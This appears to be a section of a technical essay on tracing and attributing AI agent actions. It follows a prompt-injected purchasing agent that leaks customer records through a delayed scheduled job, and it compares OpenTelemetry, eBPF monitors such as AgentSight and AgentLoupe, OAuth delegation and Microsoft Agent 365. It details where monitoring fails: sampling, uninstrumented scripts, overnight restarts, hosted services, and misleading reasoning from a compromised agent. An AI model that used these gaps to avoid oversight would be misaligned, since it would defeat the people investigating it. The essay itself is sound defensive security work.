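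The tree above also shows the run after it has finished. Tracing software normally sends a span only when the operation ends, and often in batches. Apollo GraphQL's *OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP) exporter*, a manual for the company's routing software, lists a default delay of five seconds before a batch is sent. The span for the customer query would reach the security team after the database had returned the rows. The root span would arrive last, after 14:04:26, because it covers the whole run. Ordinary trace export is therefore too late for blocking a query, but the team would still have plenty of time to delete Tuesday's job.

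### Where the tree breaks

The schedule in `jobs/sync.yml` starts the upload at 04:30 UTC on Tuesday. No other system sends the runner a request, so there is no header for it to read. If the runner has tracing at all, it begins a new trace:

```
TRACE e7a2...90bd   Tuesday 15 September 2026

SPAN  PARENT  START     SECONDS  OPERATION
a630  -       04:30:00      3    run job sync
f15c  a630    04:30:00      3    `-- upload files.outside.example
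```

Nothing in this trace refers to Monday's trace, so the analyst again has to compare the job's name with the committed file, or the size of the upload with the size of the file on the drive.

A company could repair the break by saving Monday's identifiers with the commit and having the runner look them up. OpenTelemetry lets a span in one trace carry a link to a span in another, which suits a job that starts hours after its cause. But somebody has to build this for each scheduler and keep it outside the model's control, because otherwise an agent following hidden instructions could leave the identifiers out.

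OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, still in beta, is a partial standard for programs that start other programs, such as batch systems, build services and command-line tools. The first program puts the trace context in environment variables, which are settings that the new program inherits when it starts. In the purchasing case, this could connect the job runner to the upload program, but it wouldn't connect the commit to the job that started fourteen hours later. OpenTelemetry advises against putting anything sensitive in the variables because other code on the machine may be able to read them.

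Commercial build services have fixed some of these breaks. According to its *Trace propagation across triggered builds*, Buildkite now automatically passes trace context from one build to any build it triggers. It accepts a `traceparent` header from outside only for customers who ask. That would help if the agent had started a build directly, but a scheduled job has no parent build to inherit a trace from.

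The tree also ends at any outside service that doesn't continue the trace. Span f15c would record that an upload to files.outside.example took three seconds and succeeded, with no spans beneath it. Even an outside service that handles the header correctly will usually send its spans to its own store, where Keller's employer can't read them. Agents routinely use search engines, hosted tools and remote sub-agents, so client spans with no server span below them are common. Such a span looks the same whether the service did nothing further or passed the data to other companies.

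Honeycomb offers a view that combines several traces from one agent workflow. To match them, it needs a value that the traces share. Two turns of the same conversation can share the `gen_ai.conversation.id` attribute, but a job runner isn't part of a conversation.

### Three surfaces for a security reader

Tokens, durations and error codes are useful for finding out why an agent is slow or expensive. A security reviewer also wants to know what the agent read and what it intended. AgentTrace is a logging schema that makes room for both. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, use it to check agents for harmful actions, and describe its three "surfaces":

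| Surface | What it records | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Methods the agent executes, and their outcomes | The customer query and its success |
| Cognitive | Reasoning, plans and reflections | A plan to look up every customer |
| Contextual | Data exchanged with outside resources | The text of message 7f31 and the 400 records |

A default OpenTelemetry trace covers mainly the operational surface. If the records from all three surfaces were sorted by time, a reviewer would see the hidden instruction arrive, then the plan, then the query. Zhang and colleagues use a language model as their auditor and give it the most recent records from every surface and a description of the task. They keep the log in a separate environment where agents can add records but can't read or change earlier ones.

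The cognitive surface is the least reliable. Some model providers withhold the reasoning, and when the attacker is someone else's agent, the monitor can log only its messages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent may write misleading reasoning to hide its intent. An innocent-looking plan in the log is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe, though a suspicious one is good evidence of a problem.

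AgentTrace records are also a greater burden to keep than a tree of names and durations, because the contextual surface in this case includes 400 people's records. AgentTrace wouldn't have covered Tuesday's upload, because it describes agents and the upload was run by an ordinary program without a model.

### Programs that report nothing

A span exists only if a developer has added code to create it. This work, called instrumentation, is laborious. For each agent framework, developers have to find suitable points to attach the code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have a team of AI agents do much of this work, with engineers reviewing their plans and code.

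Some companies put a gateway between their agents and outside systems and record the model calls and tool calls that pass through it. Wang, whose employer sells such a gateway, acknowledges that work inside the agent's own program and calls that take another route need separate instrumentation.

Shell commands are the biggest gap. Suppose that Keller's agent commits the job by running a script, as in the earlier example, instead of calling `commit_file`. The last tool call in the tree becomes a single line:

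```
b85e  5e90    14:04:18      2    |-- execute_tool execute_script
```

The script starts a shell, which writes `jobs/sync.yml` and then starts a version-control program, which commits it. None of these programs sends a span unless someone has instrumented it. The commit still appears in the repository's log, but without a trace identifier. Coding agents run commands like this constantly, so their traces can have the least detail where the agents are changing things.

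Passing the trace context to the script doesn't solve this on its own, because each program the script starts must also contain tracing code. Buildkite's *Configure OpenTelemetry at the cluster level* describes a setup that gives every command in a build job the address and credentials of the trace store, so that any command with OpenTelemetry support can send its own spans there. Other commands send none. Because any job can read those credentials, Buildkite recommends a token that can only send traces. OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool instead observes programs from the operating system's kernel, without changing their source code. The tool reached version 1.0.0 in October, according to OpenTelemetry (2026).

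Instrumented actions can also be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested an inexpensive rule-based filter that chose which actions their auditor should inspect. It skipped two harmful browser clicks because the benchmark had recorded the number of the clicked element on the page but not the text on the button.

### The traces that nobody keeps

Tracing produces a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one agent with several MCP tools can generate dozens of records within seconds, and a company may run hundreds of agents at once. Many companies therefore keep only a sample of their traces.

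In head sampling, software decides at the start of a trace, usually at random, whether to keep it. The last field of `traceparent` passes the decision on, so that later systems can keep or drop the same traces. If a company keeps a share *p* of its traces, the chance that it keeps at least one of *n* harmful runs is

```
P = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With *p* at 1%, a single run like Keller's has a 1% chance of being kept. The company would need 69 such runs for a 50% chance of keeping at least one. The purchasing case is worse, because the upload has its own trace. If the runner's sampler also keeps 1% and decides independently, the chance of keeping both traces is one in 10,000. Random sampling works well for performance problems because a slow page stays slow and will eventually turn up in the sample, but a leak may happen only once.

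A sampler could keep risky runs more often, but it has little information when a run begins. The attributes that OpenTelemetry recommends setting at that point, because they can affect sampling, are the operation, the provider, the model and the server's address and port. At 14:02:08 on Monday, these would have been the same as for every other request to the purchasing agent.

Tail sampling keeps or discards a trace only after the trace is complete. Engineers commonly set it to keep traces with errors or long delays. Monday's run had no errors and took 138 seconds, which is ordinary for an agent, so those rules would discard it. A security team could add a rule to keep every run that queries customer records and then writes a file. That rule would have kept Monday's run, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand, and the system has to hold all the spans of every run until it can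 apply the rule.

Spans can also go missing by accident. Apollo's manual says that when the queue of spans waiting for export is full, the software reports an error and drops new ones. Queues fill when activity is heavy, which is also when an agent that has gone wrong may be making the most calls. Apollo's software counts these failures, and a security team should watch that count, because otherwise it can't tell whether a span was dropped or the action never happened.

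Companies can sample the bulky records of model calls for performance work and keep every tool call record for security. Only four of the 14 spans in Monday's trace record tool calls from the agent's side, and these spans take up very little space without the text of prompts and results.

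## Watching effects from the operating system

When Keller's agent commits the job by running a script, its trace contains one line for the script and nothing for the programs the script starts. But those programs have to make a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), whenever they open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A monitor in the kernel can therefore record what the script did to the machine, even if the script contains no tracing code.

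Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for observing agents from outside their own code. System calls and network protocols change slowly, so a monitor that watches them needs less upkeep than tracing code inside an agent framework. Tracing inside the agent also relies on the agent's cooperation, which is unreliable once it has read a hidden instruction. Their description of the boundary between the agent and the operating system as "tamper-proof" is too strong, because an agent with administrator rights could compromise the kernel or the privileged program that loads the monitor. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar monitor, assumes that neither has been compromised.

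### Small programs inside the kernel

eBPF is a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel. An administrator attaches such a program to a hook, a point in the kernel such as the creation of a process or the opening of a file, and it runs every time the kernel reaches that point. Before loading the program, the kernel analyses it with a component called the verifier. As Cui and colleagues explain, the verifier rejects a program unless it can establish, among other things, that its loops end and that it touches only valid memory. A mistake in ordinary kernel code can crash the whole machine, so few companies would run a monitor there without such checks.

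The checks tightly limit what an eBPF program can do. Each program in *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had to work within 512 bytes of stack, the memory for immediate calculations. Monitors therefore do as little as possible in the kernel. An eBPF program puts a record of the event in a buffer and may also update a table that persists between events. An ordinary program outside the kernel collects the records and does the slower analysis.

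The alternative is to check the machine at intervals, which can miss short-lived processes. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) tested this with a monitor that listed the running processes at a set interval while a test program launched others that lasted about 16 milliseconds. The monitor found 18 of 30 when it checked every 20 milliseconds and none when it checked every 500. An eBPF program attached to process creation doesn't miss processes that start and end between checks, although records can still be lost if they arrive faster than the monitoring software can collect them.

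Kernel events also contain very little about what an action means. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, notes that eBPF programs observe calls such as `connect` and `write`, which aren't labelled "send email" or "query database". Monday's customer query would appear as a few bytes sent to the database server and many more received. The specification therefore recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop for tools that have more context.

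### AgentSight joins the model's text to the machine's events

AgentSight gets some of that context by also recording what the agent and the model send each other. This traffic is normally encrypted, so a network monitor could not read it. AgentSight instead attaches eBPF probes to the encryption library's send and receive functions. It copies the prompt just before encryption and the reply just after decryption, without any change to the agent's code.

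Someone still has to attach the probes to the right library, which can differ between agents. The method also recovers only what the connection carries in readable form. If the provider encrypts the model's reasoning separately, as in Bolin's Codex example, AgentSight's copy of it is still unreadable.

A second set of probes records new processes, opened files and network connections. A busy machine produces too many of these events to keep, so AgentSight filters them in the kernel. It tracks the agent, every program the agent starts, every program those programs start, and so on, and passes on only their events. This line of descent, called process lineage, is one of three signals AgentSight uses to connect an action with a model reply. The others are closeness in time, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and matching arguments, such as a file name that appears in both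 the reply and a later system call.

Suppose AgentSight had been running on the machine where Keller's agent ran its script. It might have collected these events, with process numbers in brackets:

```
14:04:18.20  MODEL    reply requests a script that writes jobs/sync.yml
14:04:18.35  PROCESS  agent (2210) starts bash (2291)
14:04:19.02  FILE     bash (2291) opens jobs/sync.yml for writing
14:04:19.90  PROCESS  bash (2291) starts git (2304)
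```

The shell starts 150 milliseconds after the reply, inside the window. The file opens 820 milliseconds after the reply, too late for the time signal, but the shell descends from the agent and the file name matches the reply. Git, the version-control program, runs later still and is also linked to the agent by lineage. An analyst would now have the model's request, the file and the commit in one record, whereas the agent's own log showed only that a script had finished successfully.

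AgentSight then sends the joined record to a second language model prompted to act as a security analyst. This model returns a plain-language explanation and a confidence score. It runs in the background, so the actions it evaluates have usually already taken effect.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on one prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from the page to the upload, and merged 521 events into 37. The second model gave a high confidence score for an attack because the actions didn't fit the task. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack, and the paper doesn't give a false-positive rate, which an analyst monitoring thousands of harmless builds would need.

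The researchers measured the slowdown on three coding tasks, running each one three times. It was 3.4% for reading and summarising a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a program. The "less than 3%" in their abstract is the average of these three figures. With so few runs, ordinary variation in the model's response time could account for much of the difference between tasks.

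General-purpose tools have also begun to capture model traffic. According to OpenTelemetry, version 0.7.0 of its eBPF tool added the ability to automatically extract the content of calls to Anthropic's Claude.

### When the join is a guess

Zheng and colleagues write that their three signals "definitively establish" which model reply caused which action. Wong and Chen are more cautious, and I think they are right to be, given what happens when several things run at once.

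ExecWeave links a command in the agent's log to a process on the machine only if exactly one suitable process starts within a few seconds. If there are two candidates, it records no link, because blaming the wrong agent can do more damage than leaving the link unknown.

Even with this rule, ExecWeave can link a command to the wrong process. Wong and Chen showed this with test records in which the true process was missing and one similar process remained. ExecWeave marks all such links as inferred and grades each finding by its weakest supporting link. Lineage should stop AgentSight from confusing Keller's agent with a developer on the same machine. Lineage would help much less with two sub-agents that run similar commands at the same moment, since both descend from the same agent.

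### AgentLoupe attaches a label instead

All three of AgentSight's signals fail for a scheduled job. The operating system's scheduler starts the job, so the job isn't in the agent's process tree, and AgentSight's filter discards its events before any matching begins. Even without the filter, matching by timing could fail because the job may start hours after the model's reply.

AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented this autumn, doesn't try to work out the connection afterwards. It also reads model traffic at the encryption library, but when it recognises a new prompt, it assigns a numbered label to the part of the agent that sent it. The label then moves according to fixed rules:

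| Event | How the label moves |
|---|---|
| A process starts another process | From parent to child |
| A process writes to a file | From the process to the file |
| A process opens a file | From the file to the process |
| A process runs a file as a program | From the file to the process |
| A process connects or sends data over a network | From the process to the socket, the kernel's record of its end of the connection |
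| A process receives data | From the socket to the process |

AgentLoupe keeps the labels in kernel tables and writes nothing into the files. Each label is tied to a file's inode, the file system's internal record of that file. A file can therefore go unopened for hours after the agent has exited and still pass its label to the next program that opens it.

Without limits, these rules would eventually give every later action on a busy machine the same label. AgentLoupe prevents this by starting a new label for each independent prompt. If an agent opens a file from an earlier run and inherits its label, and a user then sends a request, AgentLoupe gives the request a new label and records a link to the old one. An analyst can follow the link, but the two requests remain separate chains. AgentLoupe also blocks older labels from replacing newer ones, and labels from one session from replacing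 those from another. It logs each blocked transfer to keep a record of the possible influence.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, use similar labels to enforce rules. Several of AgentSight's authors also worked on ActPlane. In its scheme a process or file can hold a set of labels, *L*, and the basic operations only ever add to it:

```
write:  L(file)    = L(file) ∪ L(process)
read:   L(process) = L(process) ∪ L(file)
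```

If a process reads a file of passwords, it gets that file's label, and a rule can then block it from connecting to an outside address. The rule still applies if the agent reads the file through a script, because the script's process gets the label too.

### Two delayed cases

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two cases. In the first, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour. The script opened a connection that would let an outsider control the machine. AgentLoupe made 165 log entries across five model interactions. It attached the label to the script's file when the agent wrote it, to the scheduler's process when that process opened the file, and then to the connection. The analyst could follow the label back from the connection to the user's request.

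The second case spanned two sessions. One session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that coding agents read for standing guidance. A later session opened the file and, when its user made an ordinary request, ran an unauthorised command. AgentLoupe recorded 126 log entries and connected the sessions through the file. A language model that reviewed the records flagged both cases, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. These scores are the model's own estimates, so they don't measure how often it is wrong.

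The paper argues that AgentSight would miss both connections. For the scheduled job, this follows directly from AgentSight's filter. The argument is based on AgentSight's design because the paper leaves a side-by-side test on such cases to future work.

They also acknowledge they haven't measured how often labels create false links or miss real ones. Both kinds of error are plausible. For example, a job runner that stays on all night and picks up a label from one job file may pass that label to unrelated jobs it starts later.

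Agent-Warden provides some further evidence that labels can survive a handover through a file. Cui and colleagues had an agent's script write and rename a file, which an unrelated program then read. They ran this 30 times with each of two versions of the monitor on each of two types of processor, and recovered the expected chain all 120 times. The monitor slowed a separate stress test by between 0.2% and 3.5%. The researchers had designed the chain and knew what to look for, so the result shows that the rules work reliably, but not how many false links would appear on an ordinary server. Agent-Warden also leaves out the model's text, so its mark shows that the agent touched a file but not what request led to it.

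### The price of passing labels on

Bao and colleagues ran three tasks like AgentSight's, five times each, and measured both tools on the same machine. The table shows the added running time, with AgentSight's original results for comparison:

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, new test | AgentLoupe without passing labels on | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
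| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | -0.1% | 7.7% |

The negative figure means the monitored runs finished slightly faster, which shows how noisy these measurements are. AgentSight's slowdown for writing code also halved between the two tests, which used different machines, models and programs.

Passing labels on accounts for most of AgentLoupe's overhead. It added 2.8 percentage points for understanding a repository, 4.9 for writing code and 7.8 for compiling. According to the paper's text, this overhead is smallest for compiling, but the paper's table shows the opposite. The table is easier to believe, because compiling involves many files and processes and AgentLoupe has to update labels for each. Compilation time rose from 23.0 to 24.8 seconds, which most companies could tolerate on an agent's machine, though they might object on a server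 that only compiles code.

### Monday's commit and Tuesday's upload

Suppose first that Keller's agent and the job runner share one Linux machine. AgentSight would record step 4, the commit, as in the example above. It would miss step 5 because the runner doesn't descend from the agent and the upload starts nearly fourteen and a half hours after the commit, a gap about 100,000 times as long as AgentSight's longest time window.

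AgentLoupe could connect the two steps. If Keller's request received label 118, the label would move like this:

```
MONDAY   14:02  Keller's request                 new label 118
         14:04  agent           -> bash             118
         14:04  bash            -> jobs/sync.yml    118
TUESDAY  04:30  jobs/sync.yml   -> runner           118
         04:30  runner          -> upload program   118
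         04:30  upload program  -> connection       118
```

If the runner used its own copy of the repository, the label should still reach it, because the program that made the copy would open a labelled file and write a new one. On Tuesday morning an analyst could start from the connection to files.outside.example, look up label 118 and find Keller's request. The analyst would also find the supplier's email, because the agent sent it to the model as part of a prompt and AgentLoupe copies prompts.

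AgentSight's record might have been enough to prevent the leak, however, because by 14:05 on Monday it would have contained both Keller's request and the new scheduled job. The label becomes more useful after the leak, when the team needs to find the origin of an unexplained upload.

The labels may not last overnight, though. Cui and colleagues warn that Agent-Warden's file marks disappear when the machine restarts, or when it runs short of memory and the kernel discards its working record of the file. AgentLoupe's tables are also in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably clear them too. Many companies install updates and restart servers overnight. The records collected on Monday would survive, but the upload would have no label, and the analyst would have to match file names again.

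As with AgentTrace, the monitor's copy of the prompts may include all 400 customer records, so the company has to protect it at least as carefully as the customer database.

### A runner on another machine

The log line identifies the runner as runner-07, which in most companies would be a separate machine from the agent's. The company could install AgentLoupe on both, but label 118 exists only in the kernel tables of the agent's machine. When that machine sends the commit to the repository, the contents of `jobs/sync.yml` cross the network but the label does not, so the file the runner opens on Tuesday looks like an ordinary, unlabelled one. AgentLoupe has rules for network connections, but the connection in its scheduled-job test began and ended on the same machine.

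*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a label can in principle follow data between computers. Wong and Chen leave this to future work. The closest working tools carry trace identifiers instead of labels. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes DeepFlow, one such tool, which runs an eBPF collector on every machine in a cluster and follows requests from machine to machine without changes to the applications. The researchers used it to find faults in systems that serve language models but didn't test it on agents.

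OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI* explains how OBI, its eBPF tool, passes an identifier between machines. OBI can write a `traceparent` header into an outgoing web request, even if the application has no tracing code. If encryption prevents this, OBI puts the identifier in the network packet that carries the request. Only another machine running OBI can read it there, and some proxies and load balancers lose it because they replace the original packet with a new one. The feature is off by default.

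This still wouldn't connect Monday's events with Tuesday's. The runner gets the job file by sending a request to the repository. A `traceparent` header on that request would carry an identifier to the repository, but the file comes back in the reply. The repository would have to store label 118 with the file and return both, as with Monday's trace identifiers.

### A service whose kernel belongs to someone else

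Many companies rent their job runners, mailboxes and databases as hosted services, so they can't install a monitor in the provider's kernel. Wong and Chen note that local monitoring can show that the agent called a remote MCP server, but not what the server then did.

Monitoring from the operating system can miss actions inside separate services, even in a test environment that researchers control. Zheng, Wu and colleagues ran ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that invited unsafe behaviour. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. The 28 it missed included file uploads and database changes inside a service's container, a separate compartment for running software. ActPlane had a suitable rule for these actions, but its kernel hooks didn't observe the route they took.

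If the company in the purchasing case used hosted services, the monitor on the agent's machine would still capture Monday's email and customer records when the agent passed them to the model. But it would miss Tuesday's file transfer if the runner belonged to an outside provider, because the file would go from the shared drive to the provider and then to files.outside.example without passing through the agent's machine. If a vendor also hosted the agent, the company would have no kernel to observe on either day.

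A simpler identifier, the Git commit ID, could bridge some of this gap because it is the same on every machine. Monday's was 4be19c2. The runner in this example logs only the name "sync". If it also logged the commit from which it took each job, an analyst could search the repository's history for the commit that added `jobs/sync.yml`, then look for 4be19c2 in the records from the agent's machine. A company that rents its runners can't add eBPF to them, but it can choose a provider that logs the commit.

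## Who acted, and on whose authority

The commit ID 4be19c2 can lead an analyst from Tuesday's upload back to Monday's commit, but the repository attributes that commit to svc-purchasing, an account that any number of programs may use. To find out who acted, the analyst has to separate four things that logs often merge:

| | In the purchasing case | Log lines that identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A vendor's model that many other agents also use | None |
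| The running agent | The purchasing agent's run from 14:02 to 14:04 on Monday | None |
| The credential | Keller's token, then the service account's, then the runner's | All five |
| The person who delegated the task | Keller | The first two, by luck |

One agent took the first four steps and caused the fifth, but an analyst who grouped the five lines by account would count three actors: Keller, a service account and a runner. Keller's name appears in the first two lines only because the agent used her token.

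Goli argues that every agent should have a unique identity, a named owner, a record of who approved it and a list of the credentials it uses, and that knowing which model powers it isn't enough. The list would have helped on Tuesday by linking the purchasing agent to both Keller's token and svc-purchasing. But if other programs also use the service account, the list would only narrow down who acted.

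### What each login leaves in the log

An agent can log in to the customer database in three ways, and each produces a different line:

```
USER'S TOKEN     M.KELLER             | SELECT | customers | rows=400 | OK
SHARED ACCOUNT   SVC-PURCHASING       | SELECT | customers | rows=400 | OK
OWN IDENTITY     PURCHASING-AGENT-03  | SELECT | customers | rows=400 | OK
```

Giving the agent the user's own token usefully limits it to what Keller can do, but the log then doesn't show who or what acted. WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) points out that a script, an agent and a thief who has stolen the user's session would all leave the same trail.

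A shared service account works even when no user is logged in, so it suits overnight jobs. But it hides the identities of both Keller and the agent. It also makes an incident harder to contain, because disabling svc-purchasing would stop every other program that depends on it. These problems are not specific to AI. NIST reviewed risky practices reported by the public and describes many of them as problems that have plagued identity management for decades.

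If the agent has its own identity, the security team can disable it without locking anyone else out. The team can also learn what is normal for the agent, and might notice that purchasing-agent-03 had never committed a scheduled job before. But the log line no longer names Keller. The agent also needs enough access for everyone it serves, so it might read records for Keller that she couldn't open herself.

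### A token with two names

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets software act on someone's account with a limited token instead of a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) extends it so that software can trade one token for another, for either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the new token represents only the user, so the database records the first log line above. In delegation, it represents both the user and the software acting for her.

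For Monday's query, delegation would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the company's authorisation server two tokens, one that represents Keller and one that represents the agent.
2. The server checks whether this agent may act for Keller and issues a new token for the customer database.
3. The database checks the new token and runs the query.

The new token might contain these fields:

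```
{
  "sub":   "m.keller",
  "aud":   "customer-database",
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "act":   { "sub": "purchasing-agent-03" }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) is the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent. The database can then apply Keller's permissions and still distinguish the agent's query from one she typed. It must also log both names, because if it records only the subject, the entry will read "M.KELLER" as before.

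Keller might never have known which agent she was authorising. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed that the software name the agent when it asks for the user's consent, and that the agent then prove its identity before it receives a token.

### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the purchasing agent had asked a research agent to look up the supplier's customers. The research agent would exchange the token again, and the server would nest one actor inside the other:

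```
"sub": "m.keller",
"act": {
  "sub": "research-agent-11",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-03" }
}
```

The outermost actor in the chain is the current one. An analyst could read the chain from the inside out to see that the purchasing agent handed the work to the research agent, which queried the database on Keller's behalf.

This history is weaker evidence than it looks. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier actors are "informational only", and that the standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path from one exchange to the next. A server could drop purchasing-agent-03 from the token without violating the standard. The number of layers is also unreliable. In a message on The Mail Archive, a developer described finding the same actor listed twice because it had exchanged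 its token twice, and asked whether the server should merge the duplicates. The standard has no explicit rule for this.

More is lost when the second agent belongs to another company. A freight firm's server has no account for Keller, and the firm has no reason to trust her employer's list of agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications provide useful parts but no consistent way to represent such relationships. Her employer may also prefer not to tell the freight firm which internal agents it runs. Prasad and colleagues allow for this with six profiles, some of which disclose the full path, while others disclose only part of it or only the current actor. If the companies chose the last option, the freight firm's log would contain one agent, and an investigator would need the employer's records to trace the action back to Keller.

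Two other proposals cover more of the process. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines delegation across several agents with evidence of what the user agreed to. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) is designed to work with existing OAuth features and adds no new token fields.

Of these documents, only Jones's is a finished standard. The others are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards. The drafts normally expire after six months unless someone updates them.

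| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Jones | Published on the standards track, January 2020 |
| Senarath and Dissanayaka | Expired on 26 February 2026 |
| McGuinness | Draft of 30 April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November |
| Prasad and colleagues | Draft of 15 June 2026, with an expiry date of 17 December |
| Liu and colleagues | Draft of July 2026, with an expiry date of 7 January 2027 |
| Kumar | Draft of 30 August 2026, with an expiry date of 3 March 2027 |

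In an April article, WorkOS described what appears to be Senarath and Dissanayaka's proposal as a new draft, although it had expired two months earlier. A company that wants delegation records today can use the `act` field to record one agent acting for one user inside its own systems. Beyond that, it has to agree on custom rules with whoever runs the next system.

### Microsoft's agent identities

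Microsoft already sells such a system. It combines Entra, its account directory, with Agent 365, which manages agents and collects their activity, and Defender, which security analysts use for investigations.

In Entra, a company creates a blueprint, a template for a type of agent, and then creates individual agent identities from it. Purchasing-agent-03 might be the third identity from a purchasing blueprint. Each identity can have a sponsor, whom Microsoft describes as the person or group accountable for the agent. The sponsor might be the head of purchasing, so even a complete directory entry wouldn't show that Keller had set the task.

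The agent identity has no credential of its own. The blueprint obtains tokens for it, so anyone who controls the blueprint's credentials controls every agent made from it. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) recommends an alert whenever someone adds a credential to a blueprint. If an outside company published the blueprint, its credentials belong to that company and don't appear in the customer's directory. The customer can see in its sign-in logs what kind of credential the blueprint has used, but can't see unused credentials.

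Microsoft Entra records agents in the formats it already had for other accounts. It logs changes to a blueprint as application events and changes to an agent identity as events for a service principal, Microsoft's term for a software account. Some agents also have a user account, which produces user events. Existing detection rules can therefore cover agents with little change. Analysts can find agents by filtering on the `agentType` field, where any value other than `notAgentic` indicates an agent. An agent's sign-ins may appear in any of four logs, because it can log in for a user or for itself.

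These logs show that an agent signed in or that someone changed its account. Analysts see the agent's tool calls through Agent 365, which Microsoft (2026) released for general use on 1 May. Coverage of agents that use their own credentials was still in preview then.

### Finding Monday's run in Defender

Agent 365 collects spans much like those in the purchasing trace and forwards them to a Defender table called `CloudAppEvents`. Microsoft sorts agent activity into five types: one for starting an agent, one for calling a model and three for tool calls made by different routes. If Keller's agent had reported to Agent 365, an analyst could retrieve its run with a query like this, adapted from an example in LevelBlue's *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365 [Part 1]*:

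```
CloudAppEvents
| where ActionType in ("InvokeAgent", "ExecuteToolByMCPServer")
| extend d = parse_json(RawEventData)
| where tostring(d.ConversationId) == "c-5512"
| project Timestamp, ActionType, d.UserId, d.ToolName
```

The result might be:

```
14:02:08  InvokeAgent              m.keller   -
14:02:11  ExecuteToolByMCPServer   -          read_message
14:02:38  ExecuteToolByMCPServer   -          query_customers
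14:03:05  ExecuteToolByMCPServer   -          create_file
14:04:20  ExecuteToolByMCPServer   -          commit_file
```

This is much better than the original log lines because one query returns all four of Monday's steps and the person who started them. Keller appears only in the first row, and the conversation identifier connects her to the rest. According to Microsoft's *Observability attribute reference*, `UserId` is the human caller in the row that starts a run, but in the tool rows it is the agent's own user account, if the agent has one. An analyst who filtered tool calls by Keller's name would therefore find nothing.

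Analysts also can't search the arguments and results of tool calls or the text of prompts in `CloudAppEvents`, although agents must send this data and Defender uses some of it in its own views. The query result therefore omits both the 400 customers and the supplier's email. Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* suggests a search for model calls that used an unusual amount of text, but the attribute reference lists the counts needed for that search among the fields that analysts can't query.

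It is also uncertain whether an analyst can tell which agent started a hand-off. According to the attribute reference, an analyst can query the calling agent's blueprint but not its individual identity. The blueprint would show that a purchasing agent had called the research agent, but not which purchasing agent. However, LevelBlue, which tried the product in a lab, reports that the `AgentId` field does contain the calling agent's identity. A security team could check this in its own setup by staging a hand-off between two known agents.

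Some names in these rows are better evidence than others. Agent 365 rejects a record if the agent's identifier doesn't match the account that sent it. The agent's software fills in the human caller's identity, and the attribute reference describes no such check on it. Developers must also fill in every mandatory field, and Microsoft suggests using an address such as 0.0.0.0 when a scheduled trigger has no address.

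LevelBlue found that setup mistakes can go unnoticed. For days, Agent 365 accepted records while the Defender table stayed empty because a connector was off. The sending software can receive a success code even when Agent 365 discards everything, so LevelBlue treats only rows in the table as proof that monitoring works. Those rows take minutes to hours to arrive, slower than ordinary trace export but probably still soon enough for someone to delete Tuesday's job.

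Defender can also inspect some tool calls before they run. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, found that the default rules only record suspicious actions, and he advises adding one that blocks them. Customers who had already added one had to do so again after 1 July this year, when Microsoft moved Agent 365's blocking rules to a new settings page and the old ones stopped working. According to Microsoft's transition guide, records of blocked actions go to a separate table for analysts to search, but Microsoft's overview of Defender still describes them as alerts. Teams that rely on alerts should check whether blocked actions trigger them.

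### Which agents Defender leaves out

Scalzi lists agents built with Microsoft's tools (Copilot Studio, Foundry and Agent Builder), other agents whose developers have added Microsoft's reporting software, and some agents on employees' computers. The last group depends on a test version of Defender that supports Claude Code, Codex CLI and two GitHub Copilot products. Microsoft 365 Copilot isn't on the list because Microsoft operates it. Microsoft 365 Copilot's activity goes to a separate audit system, and a company can copy it from there into Microsoft's SIEM.

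LevelBlue explains that when an employee uses a personal ChatGPT or Claude account in a browser, Defender can record the person, the machine, the addresses visited and the amount of data sent, but not the prompt or the reply.

Even agents built with Microsoft's tools may not have the full arrangement. *The Identity Problem* (2026), an independent practitioners' page on msft-ai-security.pages.dev, warned in March that most Copilot Studio agents were still an older "classic" type without Entra's agent protections. The share may have fallen since Agent 365's general release, which came after that warning.

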